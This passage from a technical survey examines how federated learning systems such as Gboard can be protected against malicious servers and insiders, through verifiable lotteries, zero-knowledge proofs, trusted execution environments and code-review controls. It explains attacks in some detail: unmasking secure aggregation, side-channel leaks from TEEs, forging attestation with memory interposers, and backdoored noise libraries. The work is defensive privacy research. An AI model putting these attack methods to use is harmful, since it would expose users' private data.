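The lottery uses a verifiable random function. This takes a secret key and a public input and produces a random-looking number, along with a proof that anyone with the matching public key can check. Each key and input allow only one number with a valid proof, so a client can't draw again until it wins. Before training starts, each phone registers a public key with a registry that it contacts directly, not through the server. The registry then generates a second pair of keys for the lottery and sends the phone the secret half in encrypted form. A round has five steps:

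1. The server announces the round number and the size of the population, n. A phone drops out if n is below a fixed minimum.
2. Each phone feeds the round number into its function and gets a number β between 0 and m. It applies to join only if β < αsm/n, where s is the size of the cohort and α is slightly more than 1.
3. The server picks s of the applicants at random and sends each of them the whole list, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
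4. Each phone checks that the list has s entries including its own, that the round number is new, and that every number is valid and low enough. It looks up the public keys in the registry.
5. Each phone signs the list it received, and the server passes the signatures on. If the lists differ, the phones stop.

The factor α is needed because a lottery produces the right number of winners only on average. With α at 1.3, nearly every round has enough applicants. A malicious server can exploit the surplus by discarding honest applicants and keeping hostile ones, but this raises the expected share of hostile clients by only about 30%, for example from 1% to 1.3%. The server could gain a larger advantage by understating the population, because more clients would then win the lottery and it could choose its own from among them. The minimum for n prevents this.

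In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 of 200,000 clients are hostile and each cohort has 200 places. A server that chose freely could fill a cohort with hostile clients. Under Lotto, a cohort includes 1.3 hostile clients on average, and the chance that it includes more than ten is about 1 in 8 million.

Keeping the number of hostile clients low matters because an attacker can break secure aggregation long before it controls all but one of the clients. To unmask the sum, the server asks the clients for one of two secrets about each participant, depending on whether that participant dropped out or stayed. A server that gets both secrets can read that participant's update, so a malicious server can tell some honest clients that the target dropped out and others that it stayed. If reconstructing a secret takes t of the s clients, this attack works once 2t − s of them are hostile. With 200 clients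 and t at 140, 80 are enough. For a handwriting model protected by distributed differential privacy, Jiang and colleagues calculated a guarantee of epsilon 1.8 with Lotto and 265 with rigged selection.

In tests with up to 700 emulated clients and cohorts of up to 70, the lottery lengthened a round by about 10% at most and added less than 1% to network traffic. The work on each participating client took up to 40% longer.

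Some systems prioritize phones that are fast or have useful data, but clients can't verify the server's measurements of either. To support this kind of selection, Lotto lets the server exclude a limited fraction of the population before the draw. A malicious server would exclude only honest clients. If 5% of clients are hostile and the server may exclude 75% of the population, hostile clients can make up 20% of those remaining.

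### Who runs the key registry

Lotto assumes an honest registry. An insider who ran it could register any number of fake clients. The registry also generates the lottery keys, so the insider could work out in advance which honest phones would win a given round, and therefore when a chosen target would be exposed.

Jiang and colleagues argue that registering millions of identities would be expensive because registries usually demand proof of identity, citing Hong Kong Post's digital certificates, which require a personal ID. Few people would show an identity card to improve a keyboard's suggestions. The company behind the phone's operating system would be a more practical registry, since it can recognise genuine devices. It would be independent of a small app developer but not of Gboard, because Google makes both Android and the keyboard. Google would therefore need an outside registry, or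 at least a separate team with no administrators in common.

Even an honest registry can't exclude phones that run an insider's altered release. If the release reaches 90% of users, Lotto will select cohorts in which the insider controls about 90% of the phones.

A much smaller release could be enough when few phones are online. Suppose an app has 100 million installations, 50,000 of them are ready to train, and each cohort has 200 places. The phones have to accept an n of roughly 50,000, or too few would win to fill the cohort. An insider whose release reached 1% of users could collect a million lottery keys and enter them all, whether or not those phones were switched on. Each key has a 0.52% chance of winning, so about 5,200 would win, far more than the 200 needed. Lotto would still slow the insider down, because a chosen target would win a place only about once in 190 rounds.

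### Proving that the server combined the updates correctly

The server can still ignore updates from a fair cohort. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) makes the server prove that it filtered and averaged the updates as promised.

The proof starts from commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a parameter w, a client picks a random number o and publishes

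C(w, o) = wG + oH

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Nobody can work out w from the commitment, and the client can't later claim to have sealed a different value. Commitments also add up:

C(w₁, o₁) + C(w₂, o₂) = C(w₁ + w₂, o₁ + o₂)

Anyone can therefore compute a commitment to the total without seeing a single update.

Each client posts its commitments on a public board that nobody can delete from, and sends the committed values to the server. The server averages the updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the average. It drops updates that score below a published threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that each step was correct but reveal nothing else, not even which clients it dropped. Hiding the rejections also makes it harder for an attacker to learn how close to the threshold it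 can go.

Any client or outside auditor with access to the board can verify the proofs against every signed commitment posted before the deadline, so the server can't leave out an honest client unnoticed. The proofs would also expose the secret retraining that Zhu and colleagues used to plant advertising, if someone compared the model the clients received with the one the server proved correct.

The filter has to be simple because some operations, such as the sorting needed for a median, take a lot of computation to prove. Keeping it simple reduced accuracy only slightly. In tests with a few dozen clients, 10 to 40% of them hostile, six kinds of attack lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the simple filter, 2.8 with the median, and 1.8 with the researchers' earlier filter, which is impractical to prove.

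The proofs are slow to produce and verify. For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate 108 seconds to produce them and nine seconds to verify them. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the estimates are 30 minutes and 14 minutes. At half an hour per round, producing proofs for the 3,000 rounds that Gboard's next-word model needed would take two months. If the server might collude with clients, as an insider's server would, each client must also prove that its commitments are well formed, and checking those proofs takes another 28 minutes at the larger size. The scheme is meant for small groups of organisations, such as hospitals, which can tolerate these delays.

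The scheme does not remove two of the insider's main advantages. The server receives every update unencrypted, so it can still reconstruct the training data behind each one. The filter also assumes no more than half of the clients are hostile. If an altered app release controls most of them, the server can produce a valid proof for a poisoned model.

### Checking a plain sum

Verification is much cheaper if the server only has to add up the updates. It can then run on top of secure aggregation, so the server doesn't see them. In the scheme by Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, the server returns the masked total, and every client uses a hash of that total to generate the same list of random numbers, V, which has one entry per parameter. Client k multiplies its update by V entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the single number V · Δₖ. The clients mask and sign these numbers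 and exchange them through the server. They then remove the masks and check whether the total D that they received satisfies

V · D = V · Δ₁ + V · Δ₂ + … + V · Δₙ

Suppose two clients send (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the true total is (3, 4), but the server returns (3, 5). If the false total generates V = (2, 9), the clients' numbers are 13 and 29, which add up to 42. The left side, computed from the false total, is 51, so the clients reject that total. The server can't choose an error to fit V, because changing the total also changes V.

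In a simulation with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, this check took each client about 0.17 seconds of the nearly nine it spent on the protocol, and added eight kilobytes of traffic. Because the clients remove the masks themselves, the server never sees the finished model either. That suits companies that train together for months, but a phone that joins for a single round would still have to get the current model from somebody.

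Liao and colleagues assume that clients never help the server cheat. A server that controls even one client can defeat the check. If the server adds an error E to the total, that client adds V · E to its own number, and the two sides match again. The client could have done the same damage by adding E to its update, since the scheme has no filter for bad updates. The server also passes the clients' public keys between them, so without an independent registry it could substitute its own keys and impersonate every client except the one it was deceiving.

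### A hidden signal instead of a proof

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) describes a scheme that uses surprise tests instead of proofs, for organisations that hire an outside company to run the server. In each round, a secret schedule makes one client the verifier. That client plants a harmless backdoor in its own update, for example by training on pictures of dogs with a small red patch, labelled as birds. It multiplies this part of the update by ten so that the backdoor survives averaging. The client then tests the new model on the patched pictures. If the model labels at least 70% of them as birds, the client concludes that the server included its update. In the experiments, the rate fell to around 10% when the server left the update out.

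The test took about one second per round for ResNet-18, a common image model, compared with 1,934 seconds for a cryptographic scheme. The backdoor fades during later training, and a final stage of training on clean data removes what remains.

Detection is a matter of luck in any one round. If the server omits a fraction ρ of the clients in each of k rounds, the chance that it omits the verifier at least once is

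1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

With ρ at 10%, the method has a 10% chance of catching a server that cheats constantly in the first round, about 90% within 22 rounds and more than 99.99% within 100. It is much less likely to catch an insider who needs to cheat only once.

The experiments also tested only servers that omitted updates. A server that included every update and then added its own change might leave the signal intact. The schedule may not stay secret for long either, because the verifier announces whether it accepts each model. If it does so under its own name, the server learns the verifier's place in the schedule, which repeats once every client has had a turn. Finally, the method is awkward to combine with norm bounding, which would shrink the signal that the client deliberately multiplied by ten.

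### Splitting the server between organisations

Another approach is to have more than one organisation run the server. In *PRoVeFL*, two or more servers share the work and check one another. Each server holds one part of a secret key, and clients encrypt their updates with the matching joint public key. A client splits its update into one piece per server, sends each server its piece in encrypted form, and publishes commitments to the values.

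The servers use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. For example, to apply Krum, each server computes the distances between its own pieces of the clients' updates. Decrypting a result requires a share from every server. The servers also check each other's results against the clients' commitments. If a result is wrong, an honest server withholds its share and the round stops.

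A rogue operator at one organisation can still halt the training, but needs an accomplice at every other organisation to read the updates or get a false result accepted. This protection holds only if the organisations have separate staff, credentials and release processes, and don't all run software from the same supplier.

*PRoVeFL* must protect against an insider who controls one server and one client. The servers hide intermediate results by multiplying them all by the same secret number r. The controlled client knows its own value u, so an attacker who also sees ru can divide it by u to get r and uncover everyone else's results. *PRoVeFL* prevents this by adding a different random number to each result, too small to change the order of the results.

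The published commitments look like a more serious weakness. Unlike those of Lesaignoux and colleagues, they contain no random number chosen by the client. If the software stores each parameter in 24 bits, a parameter has only about 17 million possible values. An attacker could compute the commitment for each value and find the one that matches, without breaking any encryption. A real deployment would need to add that randomness.

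The time and communication required depend on the aggregation rule. With 200 clients, 500,000 parameters and a simple limit on the size of updates, each client took 0.73 seconds and sent 20 megabytes, and each of the two servers took about 3.5 seconds. Krum, which compares every pair of client updates, needed 26 gigabytes of communication with 200 clients and only 100,000 parameters. Splitting the server doesn't change how many malicious clients these rules can tolerate, so an insider whose altered app release controls most clients can still poison the model.

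### Proving that the noise is real

Missing noise is particularly hard to notice, because a correct result already contains random errors. Suppose a server publishes a count and protects it with discrete Laplace noise, which adds the whole number r with probability

P(r) = (e^(1/t) − 1) / (e^(1/t) + 1) × e^(−|r|/t)

If one person can change the count by at most 1, setting t = 1/ε gives a guarantee of ε. When ε is 0.5, t is 2, and the noise is zero about 24% of the time. A server that published the exact count could therefore plausibly claim to have drawn zero noise.

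*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) considers several servers that hold secret shares of clients' data and jointly publish a noisy result. The servers must prove to a verifier, such as the analyst who will use the result, that they drew their noise correctly. Checking each server alone would not be enough, because two servers could each draw from the right distribution but secretly agree to use opposite signs, so their noise would cancel out.

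Their method produces proofs 50 to about 4 million times faster than an earlier one, with the largest gains at the strictest privacy settings. The earlier method needed more than 30 minutes to protect a single number with an epsilon of 0.001.

In a 2026 revision, Sun and He also report that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a differential privacy library. The backdoor can weaken the protection by any amount, yet outsiders can't feasibly tell the library's output from that of a version without the backdoor. An insider with access to the library's code could exploit this, because a company that tested its noise by examining the output would find nothing wrong. One way to counter the backdoor is to require a proof of how the servers produced the noise.

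The discrete Laplace method works better for statistics than for large models. Its noise must scale with the summed sizes of the changes one person can make to all the parameters. If an update has a maximum length of 1 and the model has 1.4 million parameters, that sum can reach 1,183. Gaussian noise scales with the update's length instead, so each parameter needs much less of it.

When clients add the noise themselves, attacker-controlled clients can leave theirs out. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if 40% of each cohort did so, a training run meant to stay within an epsilon of 6 would reach 11.8 by its fiftieth round. Honest clients can add extra noise to compensate if they know how many others might cheat. If a lottery ensures that at most ten of 200 clients are hostile, each client can add 1/190 of the required variance instead of 1/200. The honest clients then supply enough noise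 on their own, and the total is only slightly larger than planned.

### What clients can do without the server's help

Clients can compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same model, as *Flamingo* does through its masks. Phones that use Lotto already sign a shared list, and they could also sign the model's hash with almost no extra overhead. The comparison doesn't help a phone if the attacker controls all the other clients it checks with, because they will confirm any hash. It also doesn't catch a crafted model that the server sends to everyone.

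*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that crafted models are easier to detect than the attacks suggest. It claims that a malicious server cannot both recover a lot of data and stay well hidden, especially when clients take several training steps before uploading. The paper proposes a lightweight test that a client runs on the model before training.

Even a basic test could catch MineGrad. A phone could try the model on its user's text and refuse to train if the model did much worse than the one already installed. An attacker could evade this test by pretending a new training task had just begun, since legitimate models also perform badly in the first rounds. The attack that detects a single photograph is much harder to catch. No test of the model can reveal a rigged cohort, because rigging the cohort can also work with an ordinary model.

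A phone's last resort is to add more noise than its fair share. Suppose the designers want noise with standard deviation s in the sum of n updates. If each client assumes that only h members of the cohort are honest, it adds noise with variance s²/h. The guarantee then holds as long as at least h clients really are honest. If all of them are, the total noise is √(n/h) times what the designers wanted. For a cohort of 1,000, the cost is as follows:

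| Honest clients assumed | Total noise if everyone is honest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | s |
| 500 | 1.4s |
| 100 | 3.2s |
| 10 | 10s |
| 1 | 32s |

The last row, in which each client adds the full amount of noise itself, is called local differential privacy. A larger cohort can restore the accuracy, but a system with local noise would need a million phones in every round to get an average as precise as 1,000 phones produce by sharing the noise.

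The middle rows may be a better tradeoff. Assuming that only 100 of 1,000 clients are honest roughly triples the noise but protects users even if an insider controls 90% of the cohort. The noise hides only what a phone uploads, so the server can still send back a backdoored model. The code that adds the noise also ships in the app, which the insider may be able to change.

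## Running the server in attested hardware

Cryptographic proofs are practical for simple steps such as adding up updates, but they become slow as the server's work gets more complicated. Another approach is to run an ordinary training program on a processor that shields it from the machine's operator and gives clients signed evidence of which program is running. Google now trains Gboard models this way. The design removes most of the powers a malicious server operator had in the older system, but users depend on the chip's maker and on whoever guards the machines.

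### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Other software on the same machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, cannot read or change that memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which Google uses, protect a whole virtual machine.

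A phone also needs to verify what software is running inside the isolated virtual machine, and remote attestation lets it do so. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the first software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker has certified. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design, in which that first software is a small piece of firmware. The firmware hashes the next layer of software before starting it, and each layer does the same for the next, up to the application. The phone receives the signed hashes together with the application's public encryption key, and compares the hashes with the values it accepts. If they match, the phone can use the key to encrypt its data so that only that application can read it.

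A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so Google publishes the source code and build instructions. Anyone can then compile the program and check that the hash matches. One expert could review the firmware in full, but the version for heavy workloads also includes a Linux kernel, which is far too large for one person to review.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, says that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. According to the primer, SEV-SNP does not try to stop a machine's operator from starving the program of resources, watching for indirect signs of what it is doing, or physically attacking the hardware.

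### One upload through Google's system

In the older system, each phone computed an update and uploaded it. In the new one, the phone uploads encrypted training data, and TEEs in Google's data centres do the training. Daly and colleagues described the working system in September 2026. An upload goes through these steps:

1. The workload author, an engineer who wants to train a model, writes a Python program that does the training and adds the noise. An access policy contains the full text of this program and the hashes of the software that may run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
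2. The phone downloads the policy and a public key from the key service, which runs in its own group of TEEs. It checks the key service's attestation, and confirms that the log contains both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data and ties the encrypted data to the policy. If anyone substitutes another policy, decryption fails. The upload then goes into ordinary storage, which needs no special protection.
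4. The pipeline operator, who runs the job, starts a "root" TEE. The key service checks its attestation and hands over the decryption keys only if its software matches the policy. That software will run only the program written in the policy. The root TEE can share the work with "worker" TEEs after checking their attestation too.
5. The program trains the model and releases noised versions of it to the operator. The key service records each release.

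An independent non-profit runs the log that Eichner and colleagues describe, so a Google employee could not quietly delete an entry. The policy also stays with the data, so an insider who publishes a new policy can apply it only to later uploads, not to the millions already in storage. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the same kind of key service protecting transcripts that users of the Recorder app have agreed to share.

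Federated learning was originally meant to keep data on the device, so uploading the training data is a large change. In 2024, Google's researchers revised their definition of federated learning to depend on whether clients control how others use their data, rather than on where the computation happens. Someone who defeats the TEE gets the typed text itself, whereas a successful attacker on the older system got only an update, although a single phone's update often reveals much of the text.

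The decryption keys also expire. With a 30-day limit, a job that spends six days collecting data has 24 days left to train. But a TEE has no trusted clock of its own, so according to Eichner and colleagues, an operator could keep the data readable for longer than promised by giving the key service old timestamps.

### What the author and the operator can no longer do

The table shows how the design changes the position of each insider, assuming that the hardware works as intended.

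| Role | What the design prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Workload author | Running an unpublished program on users' data, or changing the program after phones have uploaded | Publishing a program with too little noise |
| Pipeline operator | Reading uploads, leaving out the noise, or repeating a release with fresh noise | Stopping the job, choosing some settings, seeing which encrypted uploads each round uses, and altering the finished model |
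| Data-centre operator | Reading the program's memory with ordinary administrator tools | Side-channel and physical attacks |

Running the server in attested hardware helps most against an operator who surrounds one target with clients the operator controls. When each client adds only a share of the noise, this attack removes most of it. In the new system, the program inside the TEE adds all the noise. The operator can still fill 999 of a cohort's 1,000 places with fake data, but the target's data gets as much noise as it would among 999 honest users.

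The program limits each user's influence and adds noise whatever model it is training, so even a specially crafted model should not expose one person's data beyond what the privacy guarantee allows. A company can therefore keep some of its code secret, and the operator can load a private model design or data-processing step when the job starts.

Eichner and colleagues explain that the secret code must handle one user's data at a time and remember nothing between users. Otherwise it could replace a thousand other users' text with copies of one person's, and the program would add only enough noise to hide one copy. Outsiders don't need to see the secret code to check that the published part of the program enforces this rule.

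### Results on Gboard

Collecting the data first also solved a practical problem, which was that phones tend to disconnect while they are training. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model:

| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone does | Trains the model and uploads an update | Prepares and uploads encrypted data |
| Devices or uploads used | 8.5 million devices | 17.8 million uploads |
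| Time | 38 days of training | About six days of collection, followed by training |

Of the roughly 35.5 million phones available at some point during the older system's run, 20.5 million never received any work, and another 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The TEE system used every upload it had collected by the time training began. Its six-day figure leaves out training, so it is not directly comparable to the older system's 38 days.

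Google measures its privacy budget in zCDP, a form of differential privacy that uses a single number, ρ, with a smaller ρ meaning a tighter bound. The TEE-trained English model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. Google tested the models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group, and found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

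A standard formula converts ρ to the more familiar epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the two budgets correspond to epsilons of about 4.7 and 8.3, so a zCDP budget one-third the size reduces epsilon by a little under half. The older figure held only if Google added the noise, whereas outsiders can check the program behind the new one.

The improvement comes from better scheduling. A run of 5,000 rounds with 6,500 places each has 32.5 million places. If 11.8 million uploads share those places equally, no upload has to be used more than three times, and the program can space its uses about 1,800 rounds apart. The older system had to take phones when they were available, so one phone could have taken part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the older system would have needed nearly twice as much noise.

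So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

### TEEs at Meta and on clients

Meta's PAPAYA system uses TEEs for a smaller part of the work. Phones compute their own updates and upload them whenever they finish, and SGX enclaves on the server combine them. The enclaves never hold anyone's raw text. Eichner and colleagues say that PAPAYA does not let outsiders verify the server's behaviour, although *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* notes that the system records the hashes of approved enclaves in a log. Outsiders can use such a log to check that every client dealt with approved software, but they need the source code to know what that software does.

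Intel's OpenFL also puts TEEs on the clients. Before the server's TEE accepts an update, it can check which training code produced it, which makes it much harder for an altered program to send an update the attacker wrote. This is practical for hospitals that can buy suitable servers, but much less so for phone keyboards, because phones with suitable TEEs are not widely available.

### Side channels

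A TEE hides the contents of memory but not everything about how the program behaves. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for clues in that behavior that "a hypothetical insider" could use. They studied jobs that count items in groups, such as how many people use each app on each type of phone. Several worker TEEs each count part of the data and send encrypted partial results to a root TEE, which combines them and adds the noise.

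The length of those encrypted messages leaked information about individual records. In one example, the attacker fills one worker's share of the data with fake users, who all report using one of five apps on Android. The worker then adds one real person's record. If that person uses Reddit on Android, the record falls into an existing group and the message is 190 bytes long. If the person uses Reddit on an iPhone, the worker has to create a new group and the message grows to 217 bytes. The noise doesn't hide this difference, because the root adds it only after the message has crossed the network.

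Memory use can reveal the same kind of fact. A program usually stores its groups in a table that grows in a large step each time it fills up. An attacker can add fake users until the table is almost full, then see whether the target's record makes it grow. In a demonstration with a standard C++ table holding roughly 712,700 entries, adding one new entry caused a visible jump in memory activity, while adding a repeated entry did not. The attacker needs remote access to the host machine, which already has the necessary monitoring tools.

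The researchers fixed the message lengths by adding a random amount of padding. If v is the true length, the worker sends a message of length

max(v, v + τ + η)

where η is random Laplace noise and τ is a fixed amount that makes it very unlikely that the padding falls to zero. Suppose one person can change the length by at most 100 bytes, with ε set to 1 and δ to one in 10,000. The noise then has a scale of 100 bytes and τ is about 950 bytes, so a typical message grows by a little under a kilobyte. That is a lot for a 190-byte message but very little for a large one.

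For memory, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising the point at which the table grows, so that an attacker cannot tell whether one more record caused it. The padding is already part of Google's open-source library, but the randomised table was only a proposal. Four other channels remained open:

| Side channel | What an attacker needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages between TEEs | A view of network traffic | Random padding in use |
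| Amount of memory used | Remote access to the host machine | Random resizing proposed |
| Timing of messages | A view of network traffic | Open |
| Which data the program reads or writes | Root access to the host | Open |
| Which part of the code is running | Root access to the host | Open |
| When encrypted data in memory changes | Root access to the host | Open |

Root access to the host is hard for an outsider to get, but a data-centre administrator may have it as part of the job. Known methods of hiding which data a program reads, mainly shuffling and repeating memory accesses, take a lot of time and memory. The problem extends beyond Google. According to *TDXRay* (2026), a study of Intel's technology, most systems built on such hardware leave these low-level side channels out of their threat model.

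The experiments covered counting jobs, not language-model training. An update to a fixed model has the same length whatever the user typed, so the message-length attack would probably reveal little about Gboard's training. The channels that require root access are more worrying for this training, because it works directly on what the user typed.

### Rollback and forking

An insider may also be able to defeat the noise by running an approved program more than once. If the program releases the same result 100 times with fresh noise each time, the average contains only a tenth as much noise. The system therefore needs a record of past releases that survives crashes. An operator could try to get around that record by restoring an earlier saved state, called a rollback, or by starting two copies from the same state, called a fork.

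Forking is a threat even if both copies add identical noise. Suppose one copy runs a round with the target's update and otherwise only controlled clients, who send zeros. The other copy runs the same round with controlled clients alone. If z is the noise and Δ the target's update, the operator subtracts one result from the other:

(Δ + z) − (0 + z) = Δ

Google's protection relies on the key service, which keeps its records in the same place as the decryption keys. In Eichner and colleagues' basic design, an operator who wipes the records by restarting the service also destroys the keys, which makes the uploads unreadable. The production version spreads the records and keys across several TEEs so that one crash doesn't erase everything.

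Training programs save their progress encrypted, and the key service tracks which saved states are still valid. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A replacement may resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release round 200's model a second time.

In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa propose that clients audit the server instead. They argue that a group of TEEs cannot safely recover if most of them fail at once, and that the software needed to coordinate them is complex and hard to verify. In their design, each round's TEE picks a random group of clients to audit the next round. The server must show these auditors a signed record of the training so far, and an honest auditor approves only one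 continuation of any given record. The round can't produce a result until enough auditors have signed.

With 10% of clients under the attacker's control and another 10% dropping out, the design needs 129 auditors per round. If the TEE requires 86 signatures, two competing copies would need 172 between them, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign for both. Honest auditors would refuse, so the attacker would need to control at least 43 of the 129, but on average controls about 13. Over 10,000 rounds with ten million clients, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is at most about 1 in 100 million.

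For each audit, a phone downloads about five kilobytes and returns a 64-byte signature. In a run of that size, the average client would perform only 0.13 audits, so most would perform none. But an altered release sent to nearly every phone would also reach nearly every auditor. The design also fails if an attacker can tamper with the program inside the TEE, because the record that auditors check would no longer be reliable.

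### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers published several cheap attacks on the memory of machines that use TEEs. All of them use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the devices used in two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost between $50 and $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that those two work only with older DDR4 memory, while a third, TEE.fail, works with DDR5 and so affects the newest TEEs.

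*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With such a key, an attacker can sign evidence that a program is running inside a TEE when it is running on an unprotected computer. The attack relies on how server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted values, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeats. The equipment was built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, but the attacker also needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system's kernel.

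In a system like Google's, the key service releases decryption keys only after checking an attestation report. An insider who could forge that report might obtain the keys to users' training data without tampering with the key service itself.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. Eichner and colleagues, like most of the industry, also leave physical attacks out of scope.

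These attacks are easier for a technician who replaces faulty memory than for a keyboard engineer or workload author, who normally can't enter the data centre. A small app company can deny its own staff physical access by renting machines from a cloud provider. A company that owns its data centres has to rely on locks, cameras and rules about who may work alone.

An insider might avoid the data centre by attacking a machine at home and presenting it as one of the company's own. Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations issue a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor they manage. A client or key service can then reject machines without one, and the extra check takes only a few milliseconds. The proposal assumes that nobody can physically tamper with the organisation's own machines, so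 it doesn't protect against a technician with access to them. The employee who issues the certificates could presumably also certify a machine that the organisation doesn't manage.

An attacker can sometimes forge attestation reports without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that root control of the host and its firmware was enough on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

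### Adding encryption inside the TEE

In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced a form of secure aggregation that runs inside a TEE, giving one kind of job a second layer of protection. They argue that hardware alone isn't enough because researchers regularly discover new side channels and will probably keep finding them.

Each phone encrypts its numbers and sends a single message, whereas Bonawitz and colleagues' version of secure aggregation needed four exchanges. The server can add up the encrypted messages without reading them. Small committees of clients hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which comes out with noise for differential privacy already added. The TEE is used to prove that the server is following this procedure. Anyone who breaks into the TEE should find only encrypted contributions and a noisy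 total.

The committees make the system depend partly on honest clients again, since an altered app could make its phones hand over their parts of the secret. But an insider would have to corrupt enough committee members and also defeat the TEE, which is much harder than doing either alone, unless the same person controls both the app and the machines.

Google plans to use the method to measure how well the detectors work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports warnings about unwanted content. The method does not yet protect the training of Gboard's models, because it adds up numbers and the Gboard program needs to read each person's text to learn from it. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to support more kinds of computation.

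### What attestation does not check

Attestation shows which program the server is running, but not whether the data it receives is genuine. If an altered app uploads invented sentences, the approved program will still train on them.

The new system weakens poisoning in one respect. The TEE computes the updates, so an attacker-controlled client can no longer write one directly. It can only supply false text, and the program limits how much any one client's text can change the model. These restrictions help much less against an insider whose altered release reaches most users, since most of the training text could then be false.

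As with secure aggregation, honest engineers can't inspect suspicious uploads, so any filter has to be part of the published program, where the attacker can read it.

The operator can also interfere with the model before and after training. The design lets the operator supply the starting model, and a backdoored one would not break the privacy guarantee. The finished model leaves the TEE in readable form, so an insider could secretly retrain it before the company sends it to phones, as in Zhu and colleagues' advertising attack. To prevent this, phones would need to check that the model they receive is the one the TEE released.

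A harmful policy is an even simpler way around the protection. Suppose a workload author publishes a program that adds almost no noise, and a colleague signs the policy without reading it closely. The attestation would be valid, and phones would find the policy in the log and upload their data. A phone can check a signature, but it has no practical way to determine how much privacy an arbitrary Python program provides. The rigged noise library that Sun and He warn about could run in a TEE with valid attestation unless somebody spotted the problem in its source code.

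Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious or mistaken policy can leave users without adequate protection. Their system is designed to make such a policy detectable, but someone outside the company has to check the log promptly. The Japanese model's 17.8 million uploads arrived in about six days, so a reviewer who read the log once a month could easily be too late. Protection would be stronger if phones refused any policy that an independent auditor had not also signed. The design supports this, but Google's production system did not require an auditor's signature when Eichner and colleagues described it.

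The phone's checks are also part of the app, so an insider who can change the app can remove them.

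## Controls on the code and on the people who ship it

In Google's TEE system, a phone uploads data only after finding the key service's software and the access policy in the public log. An engineer who can change the app could delete this check, which is a small piece of client code, or leave it in place and add a second upload that sends the same text elsewhere. The attested server would still run exactly the published program. The cryptographic schemes have the same gap, because the app also verifies the server's proofs, compares model hashes and adds the client's share of the noise.

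Eichner and colleagues list the parties their system must withstand: data scientists, policy authors, other users, the people who write and run the server software, and data-centre staff. The list does not include the author of the client app. Daly and colleagues point out that outside auditors can now see every permitted server workload without owning a participating phone. Auditors still have to reverse-engineer the app to learn what it does, unless the company publishes the app's source code.

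### Getting a change into a release

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from the programmer to the user. Its build levels cover how a company turns source code into a finished program. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added source levels, which cover how people write and approve the code.

The highest level in SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change before it enters the protected code from which the company makes releases. They must approve the final version, so an engineer cannot get a harmless change approved and then swap in a hostile one. This would stop a lone engineer from deleting the log check. A second reviewer could also have caught the change in SLSA's example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the code altered it to redirect cryptocurrency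 to themself.

An engineer who controls two accounts can approve their own work. An administrator can turn off the review rule, add a change and turn the rule back on. The specification also lets a company exempt trusted bots from review, although its list of threats recommends that people review bots' changes too. Exempting an AI coding agent would be risky because a single engineer can direct what it writes without changing its code.

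SLSA acknowledges that it does not address two colleagues who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a hostile change that looks harmless. Such a change is easy to hide in privacy code. Suppose a noise function expects a standard deviation, which should be 0.1, and an engineer passes it the variance instead. The function then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of what it should be, and the change looks like a common mistake. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the error, two independent reviewers would catch it 51% of the time and five would catch it 83% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a reviewer who sees four approvals is likely to read less carefully.

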